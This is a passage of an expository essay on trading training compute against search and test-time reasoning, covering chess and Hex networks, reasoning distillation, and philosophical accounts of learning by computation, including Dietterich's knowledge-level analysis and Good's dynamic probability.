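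Those late layers also discard some correct answers. The researchers used nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues and found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, plus another 8,648 in which an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Most of these discarded solutions began with a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate.

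Sandmann and colleagues have good evidence that luck isn't the main explanation, although an early layer that favours checks and captures could find many such solutions by chance. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranked first just before the network's last processing step. The complete network also had to give every later move of the winning line a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. When they repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles, they still found signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker ones.

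They then adjusted the network's internal numbers to reduce its preference for safe play, which recovered 72% of the forgotten solutions. A general shift towards sacrifices could easily weaken play in ordinary positions, as training on puzzles alone did. But the result shows that some of the strength lost without search is lost because of how the network chooses between moves, even when it has already done the necessary calculation.

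A very small search would often correct these errors. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it played. This may be one reason Leela plays better when it tries each legal move and compares the values. The original training target did not cause these errors, because a search of these positions would have put almost all of its weight on the winning move.

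### Why the gap persists as networks improve

A network can improve a lot and still be just as far behind its own search, because the search uses the same network and improves with it. It is better to compare the network with a search that doesn't change. The Chessformer network was rated 2466 when it chose moves by value estimates, almost the same as the 2470 of AlphaZero with 400 simulations in the ChessBench tournament. The ratings come from different tournaments, and although both used the same reference network, the scales could differ substantially. Still, the ratings suggest that a newer network looking one move ahead plays about as well as an older one using hundreds of simulations.

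Keeping the teacher the same and varying the student would show how much of a fixed search a network can absorb, and ChessBench comes closest to doing this. Its transformer with 9 million parameters was 686 points weaker than its teacher, the one with 136 million was 452 points weaker, and the one with 270 million was 412 points weaker. In a separate test with a small transformer, puzzle accuracy stayed between 83% and 85% even when the teacher, Stockfish, had ten times as long for each assessment, which suggests that the limit lay in the student or its training.

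The gap shows that networks of these sizes, trained in these ways, still benefit from computation when they choose a move, but not that some part of the search is impossible to distill. The largest transformer was only twice the size of the next, so the slower progress between them is weak evidence of what a much larger network could learn. Changing the design also helped more than that doubling did, since the Chessformer network is stronger than the largest transformer despite being smaller.

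## When is it cheaper to compute in advance than on demand?

A network without search plays hundreds of Elo points below the same network with search, so a designer can increase playing strength with more training or more search. Additional training is done once and benefits every later decision, while additional search requires the same computation again at every move.

### The break-even point

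Suppose a search and a trained policy make equally good decisions. Training costs T, one search costs s, and one run of the policy costs p. Over n decisions, searching costs ns and the policy costs T + np. The two totals are equal when

n = T / (s − p)

and training is cheaper for any larger n. If training costs $1,000, a search costs one cent and the policy costs a tenth of a cent, the break-even point is about 111,000 decisions. Copying a network costs almost nothing, so n includes the decisions of every copy. If the policy costs as much to run as the search, training never pays.

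In ChessBench, the 8,864 days of engine time average about 1.45 seconds for each of the 530 million positions, because Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move. If labelling were the only computation done in advance, T would be 530 million times s, and n could never be less than 530 million, which is about how many positions one player faces in 13 million forty-move games. Someone who wanted only those 530 million answers could have searched each position when it came up, using the same amount of computation.

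Training the network also takes compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard estimates of six operations per parameter for each *token* (a word or other small unit of input) during training, and two when running the network. A training example therefore takes about three times as much compute as a prediction. The largest ChessBench network went through its data 2.67 times, so training it took about as much compute as eight decisions by the finished network for every labelled position. Including training, the break-even point is 530 million × (s + 8p) / (s − p) decisions, where s is the compute for one decision by search and p is the compute for one decision by the network.

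| Cost of the policy compared with the search | Decisions needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 530 million |
| One tenth | 1.1 billion |
| One half | 5.3 billion |
| The same or more | Never |

The right row depends on the hardware. The largest network reads 79 tokens for each of about thirty legal moves, which takes roughly 1.3 trillion operations per decision. A single processor core that performs 100 billion operations a second would need 13 seconds, nine times as long as Stockfish. A graphics processor is much faster but costs more to rent. Ruoss and colleagues say their networks are too slow to be practical. They were testing whether a network could approximate the search at all, not trying to save time.

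The formula also assumes that the network plays as well as its teacher, but it is weaker. A fair comparison would use a search that needs less compute and plays only as well as the network, which moves the break-even point further away. Scoring each move separately to make the labels was also an inefficient way to choose moves. Stockfish's tournament rating was 224 points higher when it spent 1.5 seconds on the whole position than when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, which takes about the same total time.

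The labelling can be worthwhile because the network generalises to positions it has never seen. A table of the same answers would save only about one search in seven, because few positions in new games were in the training data. Even if look-ups were free, the table would need about 3.6 billion decisions to break even.

### The exchange rate in Hex

A system can also divide its compute between training and search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one replaces the other. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Hex has the same simple rules at every size, so he could make the game harder by changing only the board size. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so he set its rating at zero Elo and rated everything else below it. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of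 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play one another.

On each board, the best rating that any model reached with a given amount of training computation barely improves on random play at first. It then rises by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in computation, until it levels off at perfect play. At that rate, a player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the time. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by seven, and the computation needed to start improving on random play by four. Curves fitted to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones well.

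Jones points out that a very simple model also predicts two thirds. If each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins, a player with twice the computation has a two-thirds chance of winning. Perhaps training in Hex amounts to collecting a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to the computation, but he says the agreement with the model could be a coincidence.

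Those games all used searches of 64 positions. Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 position to 512. For each tenfold increase in training computation, a player needed only about a fifteenth as much test-time computation to keep the same rating. Further training can't reduce the search below a single position, because at that point the player is using only the network.

The break-even formula shows when such an exchange saves compute overall. Increasing training tenfold uses an extra 9T of compute and saves fourteen fifteenths of every search, so it breaks even after about 9.6 × T/s decisions. A second tenfold increase uses an extra 90T and can save only part of a search that is already fifteen times smaller, so it breaks even after about 1,450 × T/s decisions, 150 times as many.

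Jones had expected test-time computation to be much "cheaper" than training and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. He explains that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play over the whole distribution of positions. Changing the network's weights to help in one position may hurt play in others, a problem search doesn't have. This explanation is plausible, but he ran no experiment to test it. The fifteenfold figure also comes from one game on one size of board, small enough for a single graphics card to reach perfect play in under three hours.

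### Longer reasoning or more training

A language model can use test-time computation by writing out its reasoning before it answers or by making several attempts, both of which use more tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The best models in one band of training computation reached 70% with about 111,000 tokens, while models with a tenth as much training computation needed 1.6 million.

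Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a tenth of the training requires 25 times as much test-time computation (1.4 orders of magnitude) for the same performance, although those two token counts differ by only a factor of 14. Either figure is close to the fifteenfold rate in Hex, but this comparison is much rougher because it averages over models of different ages and designs, and a small model uses less computation per token than a large one.

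Two models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a cleaner comparison. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, was trained with about nine times as much computation as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that extra reasoning helps small models mainly on easier tasks. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives a similar pattern from a simplified mathematical model in which a scorer picks the best of several attempts. If the scorer is good and the task is easy, using computation for extra attempts improves results more than using the same amount for extra training. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

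The exchange between training and inference compute also has limits. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off after a certain number of tokens, and then only a better-trained model scores higher. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* puts the useful range at a few orders of magnitude in either direction.

A designer who expects many attempts per question does better to train a smaller model on more data. Roberts and colleagues trained or collected 106 small language models and compared them with fixed budgets for training and for use. On a test of multi-step arithmetic, the best choice was a model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 115 billion tokens. The budget for use allowed it 27 attempts per question, and it got at least one right on 57.9% of questions. The usual rule for dividing a training budget would favour a model with 901 million parameters, trained on about 5 billion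 tokens. The same budget for use allowed that model one attempt per question, and it scored 18.4%. The smaller model did better on all eight of their tests.

This measure, called pass@k, counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is correct. The gain is therefore useful only if one can recognise the correct attempt, for example with a *verifier*, a procedure that checks answers. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result may not hold at the size of commercial systems.

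Falling prices make the calculation harder. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. If use stays level and the cost falls steadily by a factor of 5 a year, all future reasoning will cost as much as seven and a half months of reasoning at today's price. Training that costs more than this would never pay for itself. But distillation causes part of the fall in price, so some of the saving comes from training.

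### From long reasoning to short

To distil long reasoning, a developer lets a model reason at length, keeps the good results and trains the same model or a smaller one to reach those results with less text. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the compute-heavy policy as exploring and verifying, and the distilled policy as executing quickly.

In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) tested how much reasoning a model can skip. They made two copies of Qwen3-4B, an open language model. They gave the teacher a problem and the first part of a written solution, and gave the student only the problem. The student wrote an answer, and training moved its probabilities at every token towards the teacher's. The student therefore learned to continue as if it had already worked through the part of the solution given only to the teacher. The researchers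 used only problems that the teacher had solved correctly.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model (the teacher) scored 94% using about 2,300 tokens of reasoning and answer. With its reasoning mode off, it scored 86% using 260 tokens. A student trained with all the reasoning hidden scored 92% using about an eighth of the teacher's tokens, which saves about 2,000 tokens per question. Producing the teacher's solutions to the 7,500 training problems took roughly 17 million tokens, so the student has to answer about 8,600 questions to save that many, and those solutions are only part of the compute used in advance.

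The student also makes more mistakes, which reduces the saving. If distillation adds errors at a rate e, and avoiding one error is worth c tokens, the saving per decision is s − p − ec. Here e is 0.02, so the student is worth using only if avoiding an error is worth less than about 100,000 tokens. That may be true for homework help but not for a medical dose.

Graph colouring gave a very different result. The task is to colour the points of a network, or graph, so that no two connected points have the same colour. Kalwar and colleagues trained on graphs that need three or four colours and also tested on graphs that need six.

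| Version of Qwen3-4B | Familiar kind of graph | Six-colour graphs | Tokens on familiar graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with full reasoning | 92% | 45% | About 6,000 |
| Student, 70% of reasoning hidden | 97.5% | 79.5% | 3,274 |
| Student, all reasoning hidden | 11.5% | 10.5% | About 70 |
| Trained to copy finished solutions | 88.7% | 11.4% | 68 |

Hiding part of the reasoning made the student model perform better with less compute. Kalwar and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on the student's own attempts. When all of the reasoning was hidden, the student scored below the 29% that the original model achieved with its reasoning mode off. They conclude that a model can't fully absorb the reasoning for this task.

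The last row complicates that conclusion. A model trained to imitate finished solutions, with no reasoning steps, coloured new graphs of the familiar kind almost as well as the teacher, using about a hundredth of the tokens. But this skill did not transfer. The model nearly always failed on six-colour graphs, and on GSM8K it scored zero and kept writing until it reached the length limit.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues found a more gradual version of the same loss in *Learning through Internalization* (2026). They trained small transformers to keep a running total that wraps round like a clock, writing down each intermediate value, and then removed those values from the training examples one at a time. As the networks learned to skip more steps, their accuracy fell on inputs from a different distribution. Wider networks learned to skip steps more reliably than deeper ones of the same size,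 which suggests that the networks don't just carry out the old steps one layer at a time. Tsilivis and colleagues think the networks may find shortcuts that generalise less well. Their formal definition of *internalization* requires the fast system to agree with the slow one on every input, which none of the distilled models in the table does.

Training can improve a model's answers while making its reasoning worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined medical models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. Their final answers were more often right, but factual errors became more common in every kind of reasoning step, by 15.6 to 20.4 percentage points in most kinds and by more in the steps that propose a diagnosis. A doctor who relied on the explanation would be worse off.

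Which text the developer removes also matters. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) found that a model could stop writing once it reached its answer and lose almost no accuracy. Heavy cuts to the reasoning before the answer lowered accuracy, most of all on AIME24, the hardest of the paper's three mathematics tests.

### When stored shortcuts slow a system down

Researchers met a related problem, known as the *utility problem*, in the 1980s, when programs stored what they learned as explicit rules. PRODIGY, a planning program, searched for a solution, used its knowledge of the domain to prove why a choice had succeeded or failed, and turned the proof into a rule for guiding later searches. But it then had to check at each decision whether the rule applied. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, pointed out that a rule is useful only if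 it saves more time in total than these checks take.

Suppose a rule takes 1 millisecond to check and saves 50 milliseconds of search, but applies to only one decision in a hundred. Checking it takes 1 millisecond per decision and saves half a millisecond on average, so the program gets slower even though the rule is correct. A thousand such rules would add an average of half a second to each decision.

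Minton dealt with this by measuring each rule in use and discarding those that took more time than they saved. According to Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Minton's longer account, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of its rules and solved problems two to three times as fast in three domains, which were stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs. *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations through Explanation-based Analysis of Retrieval Failures* reports that in another planner, UCPOP+EBL, matching time grew as rules accumulated during training, until it wiped out any gain from them.

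A neural network avoids this growth because it uses everything it has learned in one fixed computation instead of checking a list of rules, so p stays the same however many examples it has learned from. The designer still faces the same problem when choosing the network's size. A larger network may judge each position better, but if it takes twice as long, the search can examine only half as many positions in the same time.

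### Why the best systems do both

The exchange rate in Hex implies that the cheapest system usually combines training and search. If ten times the training replaces a fifteenfold search, then 1% more training reduces the search needed by about 1.18%, since log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18. More training is worth buying as long as 1% of T costs less than 1.18% of the total search bill, ns. The cheapest mix is therefore the one where

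T = 1.18 × ns

which puts about 54% of the money into training and 46% into search. For a hundred times as many decisions, the best plan is to train about eight times as much and make each search about twelve times smaller. A policy with no search becomes the best choice only when n is so large that the ideal search has shrunk to a single position. This calculation assumes that the exchange rate stays constant, which Jones found only over a limited range.

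Positions also differ in ways that an average doesn't show. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied how often each position came up when AlphaZero models played Connect Four. A few positions were very common and most were rare. The networks' value estimates were most accurate for the common positions, which come mainly from early in the game. A conventional search takes longest to solve these early positions because so much of the game remains. The networks judge the rarer late positions less accurately, but a search can solve them quickly. Training therefore helps most with the positions that take longest to search, and search can handle much of what the network learns badly.

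This division of labour can fail. In checkers and the board game Oware, many games reach the same few endings, so some late positions are common too. Neumann and Gros found that as networks grew, they became more accurate on these late positions, which matter less, and less accurate on early ones. Beyond a certain size, the networks played worse.

Chess programs combine computing in advance with computing on demand in different proportions. Stockfish 16 uses a small, specialised network trained on the value estimates of an earlier version of Stockfish, so the network learned from search. It is fast enough for Stockfish to apply it to a very large number of positions. Leela Chess Zero uses a much larger network and examines far fewer positions.

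## Is it learning if nothing new has been observed?

PRODIGY's rules covered choices that it could already have worked out by searching. In 1986 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich concluded that, in one important sense, such programs don't learn anything. He later rewrote the argument as *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, with a stricter definition of what a program knows. By that definition, AlphaZero learned nothing about chess. In an opposing tradition in probability and logic, a reasoner can learn by thinking alone, but it is hard to measure how much.

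### What a program knows when time is unlimited

Dietterich starts from the *knowledge level*, a way of describing programs that Allen Newell introduced in 1981. An observer ignores the code and describes a program only by its goals, its possible actions and what it knows. The observer predicts that the program will take an action it knows will lead to a goal. In Dietterich's example, Garfield is hungry, knows there is lasagna in the refrigerator and knows how to open the door, so he will probably eat the lasagna.

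No real program follows up every connection between its knowledge and its goals, so its behaviour may not show everything it knows. Dietterich therefore defines a program's *computational closure* as everything it could work out with unlimited time and memory. A program shows *knowledge-level learning* if its closure changes over time. If the closure stays the same and the program only gets better at using the time and memory it has, Dietterich calls this *symbol-level learning*.

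Newell gave the example of a chess program that can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions. More time wouldn't help, because the program lacks a fact. A program that blunders because it had only one second to think isn't missing knowledge in this sense.

### Safe to stack

One of Dietterich's test cases is a program that decides whether one object can safely go on top of another. The program starts with a *domain theory*, a set of rules from which it can prove the answer for any two objects. Suppose the theory says that an object can go on anything heavier, and that weight is volume times density. The program then speeds itself up by *explanation-based generalisation*, the same technique that PRODIGY used:

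1. A teacher shows it a safe pair. Object a has a volume of 3 and a density of 2, while object b has a volume of 5 and a density of 4.
2. The program proves from its theory that the pair is safe, since a weighs 6 and b weighs 20.
3. It finds the weakest conditions under which the same proof would work. The particular numbers drop out, because the proof needs only the first product to be smaller than the second.
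4. It stores a general rule: x can go on y if volume(x) × density(x) < volume(y) × density(y).

From then on, the program can recognise pairs like this with two multiplications and a comparison, without building a proof. But it could have proved that the teacher's pair was safe before seeing the example, which only identified a proof worth shortening. With unlimited time, the program would give the same verdict on every pair before and after the example, so this is symbol-level learning.

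Dietterich contrasts this with Prolog, a programming language that draws conclusions from stored facts. If someone enters that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, Prolog can conclude that Socrates is mortal. It cannot conclude that Homer is mortal, however long it computes, until someone adds that Homer is a man. Dietterich argues that knowledge-level learning always involves both an input from outside and a change in behaviour that the input causes.

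### AlphaZero by the same test

Before training, AlphaZero has the rules, a search and a network with random weights. If the search could run indefinitely instead of stopping at 800 simulations, it would eventually try every move with a nonzero prior, even one that 800 simulations would miss. The same would happen at every later position, until the search reached the ends of games. It could count the exact results there any number of times, so in the long run they would outweigh the network's errors.

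The untrained and trained programs would therefore both play perfectly. Their closures are the same, so AlphaZero's training on thousands of processors was symbol-level learning. In Dietterich's terms, the trained program is merely nearer to closure because it "remembered results from the previous computation".

AlphaZero's random moves complicate this slightly, because Dietterich counts genuine randomness as an input. But an input must also change what the program would do at closure, and these moves don't, because a program that can search the whole game plays perfectly whatever random numbers it drew in training.

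The answer changes if we look at the network alone. Dietterich noticed this with LEX, a program that solved integrals and learned which operation to try first. LEX could already solve every solvable integral, given enough time, so as a whole it learned only at the symbol level. But the part that recommended operations, considered separately, learned at the knowledge level, because it could recommend nothing before training and made useful recommendations afterwards.

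AlphaZero's network is in the same position. It performs a fixed amount of computation, so unlimited time adds nothing to its answers, and its closure is just what it outputs. The search supplies examples from outside the network, and training on them changes those outputs. The network has therefore learned, even by Dietterich's definition, and it is the part that remains if an engineer removes the search.

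That part also makes mistakes, whereas Dietterich describes symbol-level learning as improving a program without making it less correct. In *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning*, Flann and Dietterich (1989) explain how a program can learn errors even when it learns from proofs. LEX2, a later version of LEX, solved the integral of 5x² by moving the 5 outside the integral. It could prove that this operation leads to a solution for any constant times a power of x, except the power −1. But it then assumed the operation was the best choice wherever it worked. For 0x⁴, it is better to simplify the product to 0 and integrate that.

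LEX2 made an *inductive leap*, a conclusion that its knowledge didn't guarantee, and Flann and Dietterich count this as knowledge-level learning. AlphaZero's network makes a similar leap whenever it evaluates a position that no search has examined, so distillation does more than store deductions in a faster form.

### The trouble with ideal reasoners

Closure is a good test of whether more thinking could ever fix a failure, but a much less convincing description of what someone knows. A beginner who has just read the rules of chess has the same closure as the world champion, at least about the game itself, because either would play perfectly with unlimited time. By that measure, Bob also knows as much about Nim as Alice does.

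Dietterich accepts that two programs with the same behaviour contain the same knowledge at closure, even if one is far slower. He acknowledges that his definition misses the kind of learning the stacking program does. Herbert Simon's 1983 definition would include it, since Simon counted as learning any adaptive change that lets a system do the same tasks more efficiently and effectively the next time.

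Probability theorists have a similar difficulty, the problem of *logical omniscience*. The standard rules of probability require a person to give every logical truth a probability of 1, and a conclusion at least as high a probability as the premises that imply it. So anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem that follows from them, and anyone certain of the rules of chess must already be certain of the result of best play from any position.

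The statistician Leonard Savage, who had built a leading theory of this kind, admitted the problem in 1967. Someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate the digit first to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed letting probabilities change through thinking or calculation, with no new evidence about the world. He called these *dynamic probabilities* in *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977). Chess was a natural example because a real player can sensibly think that White will probably win, then change their mind after ten minutes of analysis.

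AlphaZero's value estimates behave in much the same way. In the earlier search, the program treated the untried move C as worth 0, an expected score of 50%. One simulation raised this to 0.43, or about 72%, though the program had observed nothing.

The philosopher Ian Hacking tried to show, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), that a reasonable person can be uncertain about mathematical facts. A standard argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that are certain to lose. Suppose Carol gives each possible value of a distant digit of pi a probability of 0.1. She will sell a ticket for ten cents that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. If the digit is 7, she is certain to lose 90 cents, because the digit could not have been anything else.

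But a bookmaker can exploit Carol only if the bookmaker knows the digit. One who is as ignorant as she is can't tell whether to buy the ticket from her or sell it to her. Hacking therefore replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. Carol must be certain of a logical truth only after she knows it is one, and she may treat all ten digits as possible until she has ruled out nine of them.

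Hacking's rule allows for learning by thought, but it is also very lenient. If Carol never works out the obvious consequences of her beliefs, she has little to correct. Bob doesn't break the rule in Nim either, although we can use it to describe what he lacks, which is that he hasn't ruled out the losing moves.

### A digit of pi and the toss of a coin

Suppose Carol now considers two bets. One is on the digit of pi in decimal place 10^30, far beyond the hundreds of trillions of digits that anyone has computed. The other is on the next toss of a coin that may be biased, though she has no idea how much or in which direction. She gives the digit a one in ten chance of being 7 and the coin an even chance of landing heads.

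With unlimited time, Carol could calculate the digit, and her probability would become 0 or 1, because the definition of pi determines the answer. Thinking about the coin for just as long would leave her probability at one half, because nothing she knows determines the coin's bias or the result of the toss.

Observing earlier results helps Carol predict a coin of unknown bias, but isn't known to help her predict a digit of pi. If she starts by treating every bias as equally likely and then sees seven heads in eight tosses, her probability of heads on the next toss rises from 0.5 to (7 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.8. Seeing eight earlier digits of pi, or a trillion, gives her no known reason to change the one-in-ten probability she assigns to each possible value of a later digit.

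Good and Dietterich would agree that Carol has to see some tosses to learn about the coin, but they differ over the digit. For Good, calculating the digit changes a perfectly reasonable probability, whereas for Dietterich it was already in Carol's closure. Even if a friend with a much faster computer told her the digit, she would gain no more knowledge in Dietterich's sense than the stacking program gained from its teacher.

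If Carol has to bet within a minute, though, her closure can't help her with either uncertainty. One is about mathematics and the other is about the world, but that difference matters only when she can choose between doing a calculation and running an experiment.

### What a calculation is worth

If probabilities can change through thought, a reasoner needs some way to decide which thoughts are worth having. Suppose a chess player expects to score 0.55 points with move A and 0.50 with move B. Ten minutes of analysis has a one in four chance of showing that B is really worth 0.80, and otherwise will show that it is worth 0.40. Without the analysis she plays A and expects 0.55. With it, she plays B if it turns out well and A if it doesn't, and expects

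0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.61

The analysis is therefore worth about 0.06 points. If it could never raise her estimate of B above 0.54, it would be worth nothing for this decision, however much she learned about B.

The possible later values of B must average 0.50, its present value, because a player who expected analysis to raise B on average should already rate it more highly. This somewhat constrains dynamic probabilities, and they can also be checked against results. Positions that a player rates at 70% should earn about 70% of the points over many games.

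The harder problem is how she arrives at the one in four. She may remember how similar sacrifices turned out, but working out the figure properly would also take analysis, and she would have to decide whether that analysis was worth her time. At some point she has to rely on a rule that she doesn't stop to justify, and AlphaZero's search formula is such a rule.

This practical value depends on the decision, so it doesn't measure how much information the calculation produced. That amount is zero by the usual measure from logic, which defines a statement's information by the possibilities it rules out. A valid conclusion rules out nothing that the premises hadn't already ruled out. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this a "scandal of deduction". *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) pairs his complaint with one from the philosopher Michael Dummett, which amounts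 to the puzzle about Paul More's missing proof, applied to the whole of mathematics.

Carl Hempel had defended the usual view by saying that a theorem can be "psychologically new" to someone who hadn't noticed that the axioms implied it. Sagüillo (2014), in *Hintikka on Information and Deduction*, replies similarly that "propositions imply and people infer". Whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on whether anyone knows that it does, so the rules of Nim can contain every verdict even if Bob doesn't know the verdicts. But this distinction doesn't measure how much Bob would gain by finding out.

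Hintikka wanted a measure of information that reasoning can increase. Hintikka (2005), in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, points out that some possibilities a statement seems to leave open are merely apparent, and that it takes reasoning to rule them out. *Depth information* counts only the real possibilities, so no deduction can increase it. *Surface information* also counts the apparent ones, so it grows as reasoning eliminates them.

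In Nim with piles of 3, 4 and 5, there are twelve legal moves, and a beginner might think that any of them could win or lose. That makes 2^12 = 4,096 apparent combinations, of which the rules allow only one. If the beginner finds all the combinations equally likely, solving the position adds 12 bits of surface information and no depth information. If the beginner gives each move only a one in twelve chance of winning, the same solution adds about 5 bits. This is a weakness in surface information as a measure, because the amount depends on the beginner's starting probabilities and the rules don't favour either set.

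Hintikka saw no interesting way to weight merely apparent possibilities, and suggested measuring surface information by how difficult they are to eliminate. This measure reflects the amount of work better than its usefulness, since finding the distant digit of pi would take an enormous calculation and be of little use to anyone but Carol. The difficulty also depends on who does the work, because Alice can eliminate the losing moves in seconds.

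Hintikka's formal theory has a more serious gap. Surface information grows in this theory when an argument introduces new individuals, as a geometrical proof might by adding a point to a figure. D'Agostino and Floridi object that *propositional logic*, which deals only with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not", would then never add any information. Yet its problems can be so hard that no practical method can solve all of them unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

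The gap matters for games because we could in principle write any finite game as one formula, with an "or" for each of a player's choices and an "and" for each of the opponent's. If Hintikka's formal theory is right, solving chess would add no surface information, so the calculation for Nim follows his general idea but not his formal theory.

D'Agostino and Floridi propose to grade inferences by their use of *virtual information*, which is any temporary assumption that the premises don't contain. Say we know that Alice is in Paris or Rome, that if she is in Paris she is in Europe, and that if she is in Rome she is in Europe. To conclude that she is in Europe, we suppose that she is in Paris, then suppose that she isn't, and get the same answer both times. Harder inferences need suppositions inside suppositions. They treat an inference as uninformative only if it needs no virtual information,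 and show that a fast procedure can recognise every such inference.

A player who searches reasons in a very similar way: suppose I take two from this pile, and suppose my opponent then takes one from that. This suggests a rough measure of what a fast policy has gained, which is how deeply a player without it would have to nest such suppositions. Alice also gets credit under this measure, which she does not under closure. Like epiplexity, the measure accounts for how much a reasoner can compute, not just what follows in principle.

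### A proof that nobody had

The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of all these views. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the AI model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of code long, and the organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, endorsed it the next day.

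Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026, *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误*) describes a further check that nobody had altered a definition or added an axiom. If a proof passes, its theorem was already in the deductive closure of what anyone with Mathlib knew. Dietterich's definition would class the proof as symbol-level learning, like the rule for stacking objects.

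That is true, and it matters because it explains why nobody needed an experiment to confirm the result. Claude had learned from a great deal of human writing, so observation helped produce the system that found the proof, but the proof doesn't use any of those observations as a premise. Still, closure doesn't explain why the announcement was news. Before the announcement, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was in the closure, since it might have been false or impossible to settle from the axioms. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years. Once they had one, 新智元 reports, one independent checker accepted it in just under 28 minutes and another in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

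Dynamic probability does better here because it can describe how opinion changed both before the proof and because of it. The Riemann hypothesis says that a certain class of *zeros* of Riemann's function, the points where it equals zero, all lie on one line. *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026) reports that people had already checked more than 12 trillion of these zeros and found every one on the line. A mathematician could reasonably have become more confident after each batch, although no finite number of zeros could prove the general statement.

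But the size of the change in probability is a poor guide to how much the proof achieved. Someone who was already 95% sure gained only 0.07 bits from learning that the hypothesis was true, while Carol would gain 3.3 bits from learning any digit of pi that she had no idea about. The proof is worth more than the digit because mathematicians can now rely on everything they had derived from the hypothesis and may be able to use the proof's methods to solve other problems.

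Mathematicians can use the theorem immediately, but learning the methods will take them longer. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published the proof only as code, with a four-page note and no paper to explain it. For now, most mathematicians are a little like Bob after someone has told him the winning move in one position of Nim. He can play the move and check that it wins, but he still needs Alice's rule for the next position.

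## Where does the information in the trained network come from?

The AlphaZero network in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament has 27.6 million parameters, which take up about 110 megabytes at 32 bits each. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, as Finzi and colleagues point out, and the training program is short too. Either most of the 110 megabytes hold no information, or training produced information that the rules didn't contain. Which is true depends on how much computation we allow for describing the network.

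### What processing can't add

*Mutual information*, I(X; W), is the average number of bits that knowing X saves someone who wants to record W. The *data processing inequality* limits what computation can do to it. If a process turns X into Y and has no other contact with W, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Suppose Carol has one of two coins and thinks each equally likely. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. A single toss gives her 0.28 bits of information about which coin she has. If she uses that toss to simulate a million more and trains a network on them, she still has at most 0.28 bits about the coin.

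In self-play, X is the rules. Because the rules are fixed, they have no mutual information with anything that could have turned out differently, such as how often a particular opponent falls for a trap. The inequality therefore implies that AlphaZero's network cannot learn such things from self-play. But it does not limit what the network can learn about chess itself. The result of best play is fixed, so its entropy is zero and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0.

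### A 110-megabyte file with a short description

Kolmogorov complexity does apply to a fixed object, such as a file of weights. Let r be the rules, t the training program, s the random seeds and w the finished weights. We can write one program that contains r, t and s in full, plus a short instruction to run t on r and s and print the result. The shortest program that prints w, whose length is K(w), can't be longer than this one:

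K(w) ≤ |r| + |t| + |s| + c

The constant c covers the instruction that joins the parts. The argument holds only if training is exactly repeatable. If thousands of processors send in their games in an unpredictable order, s must also record that order.

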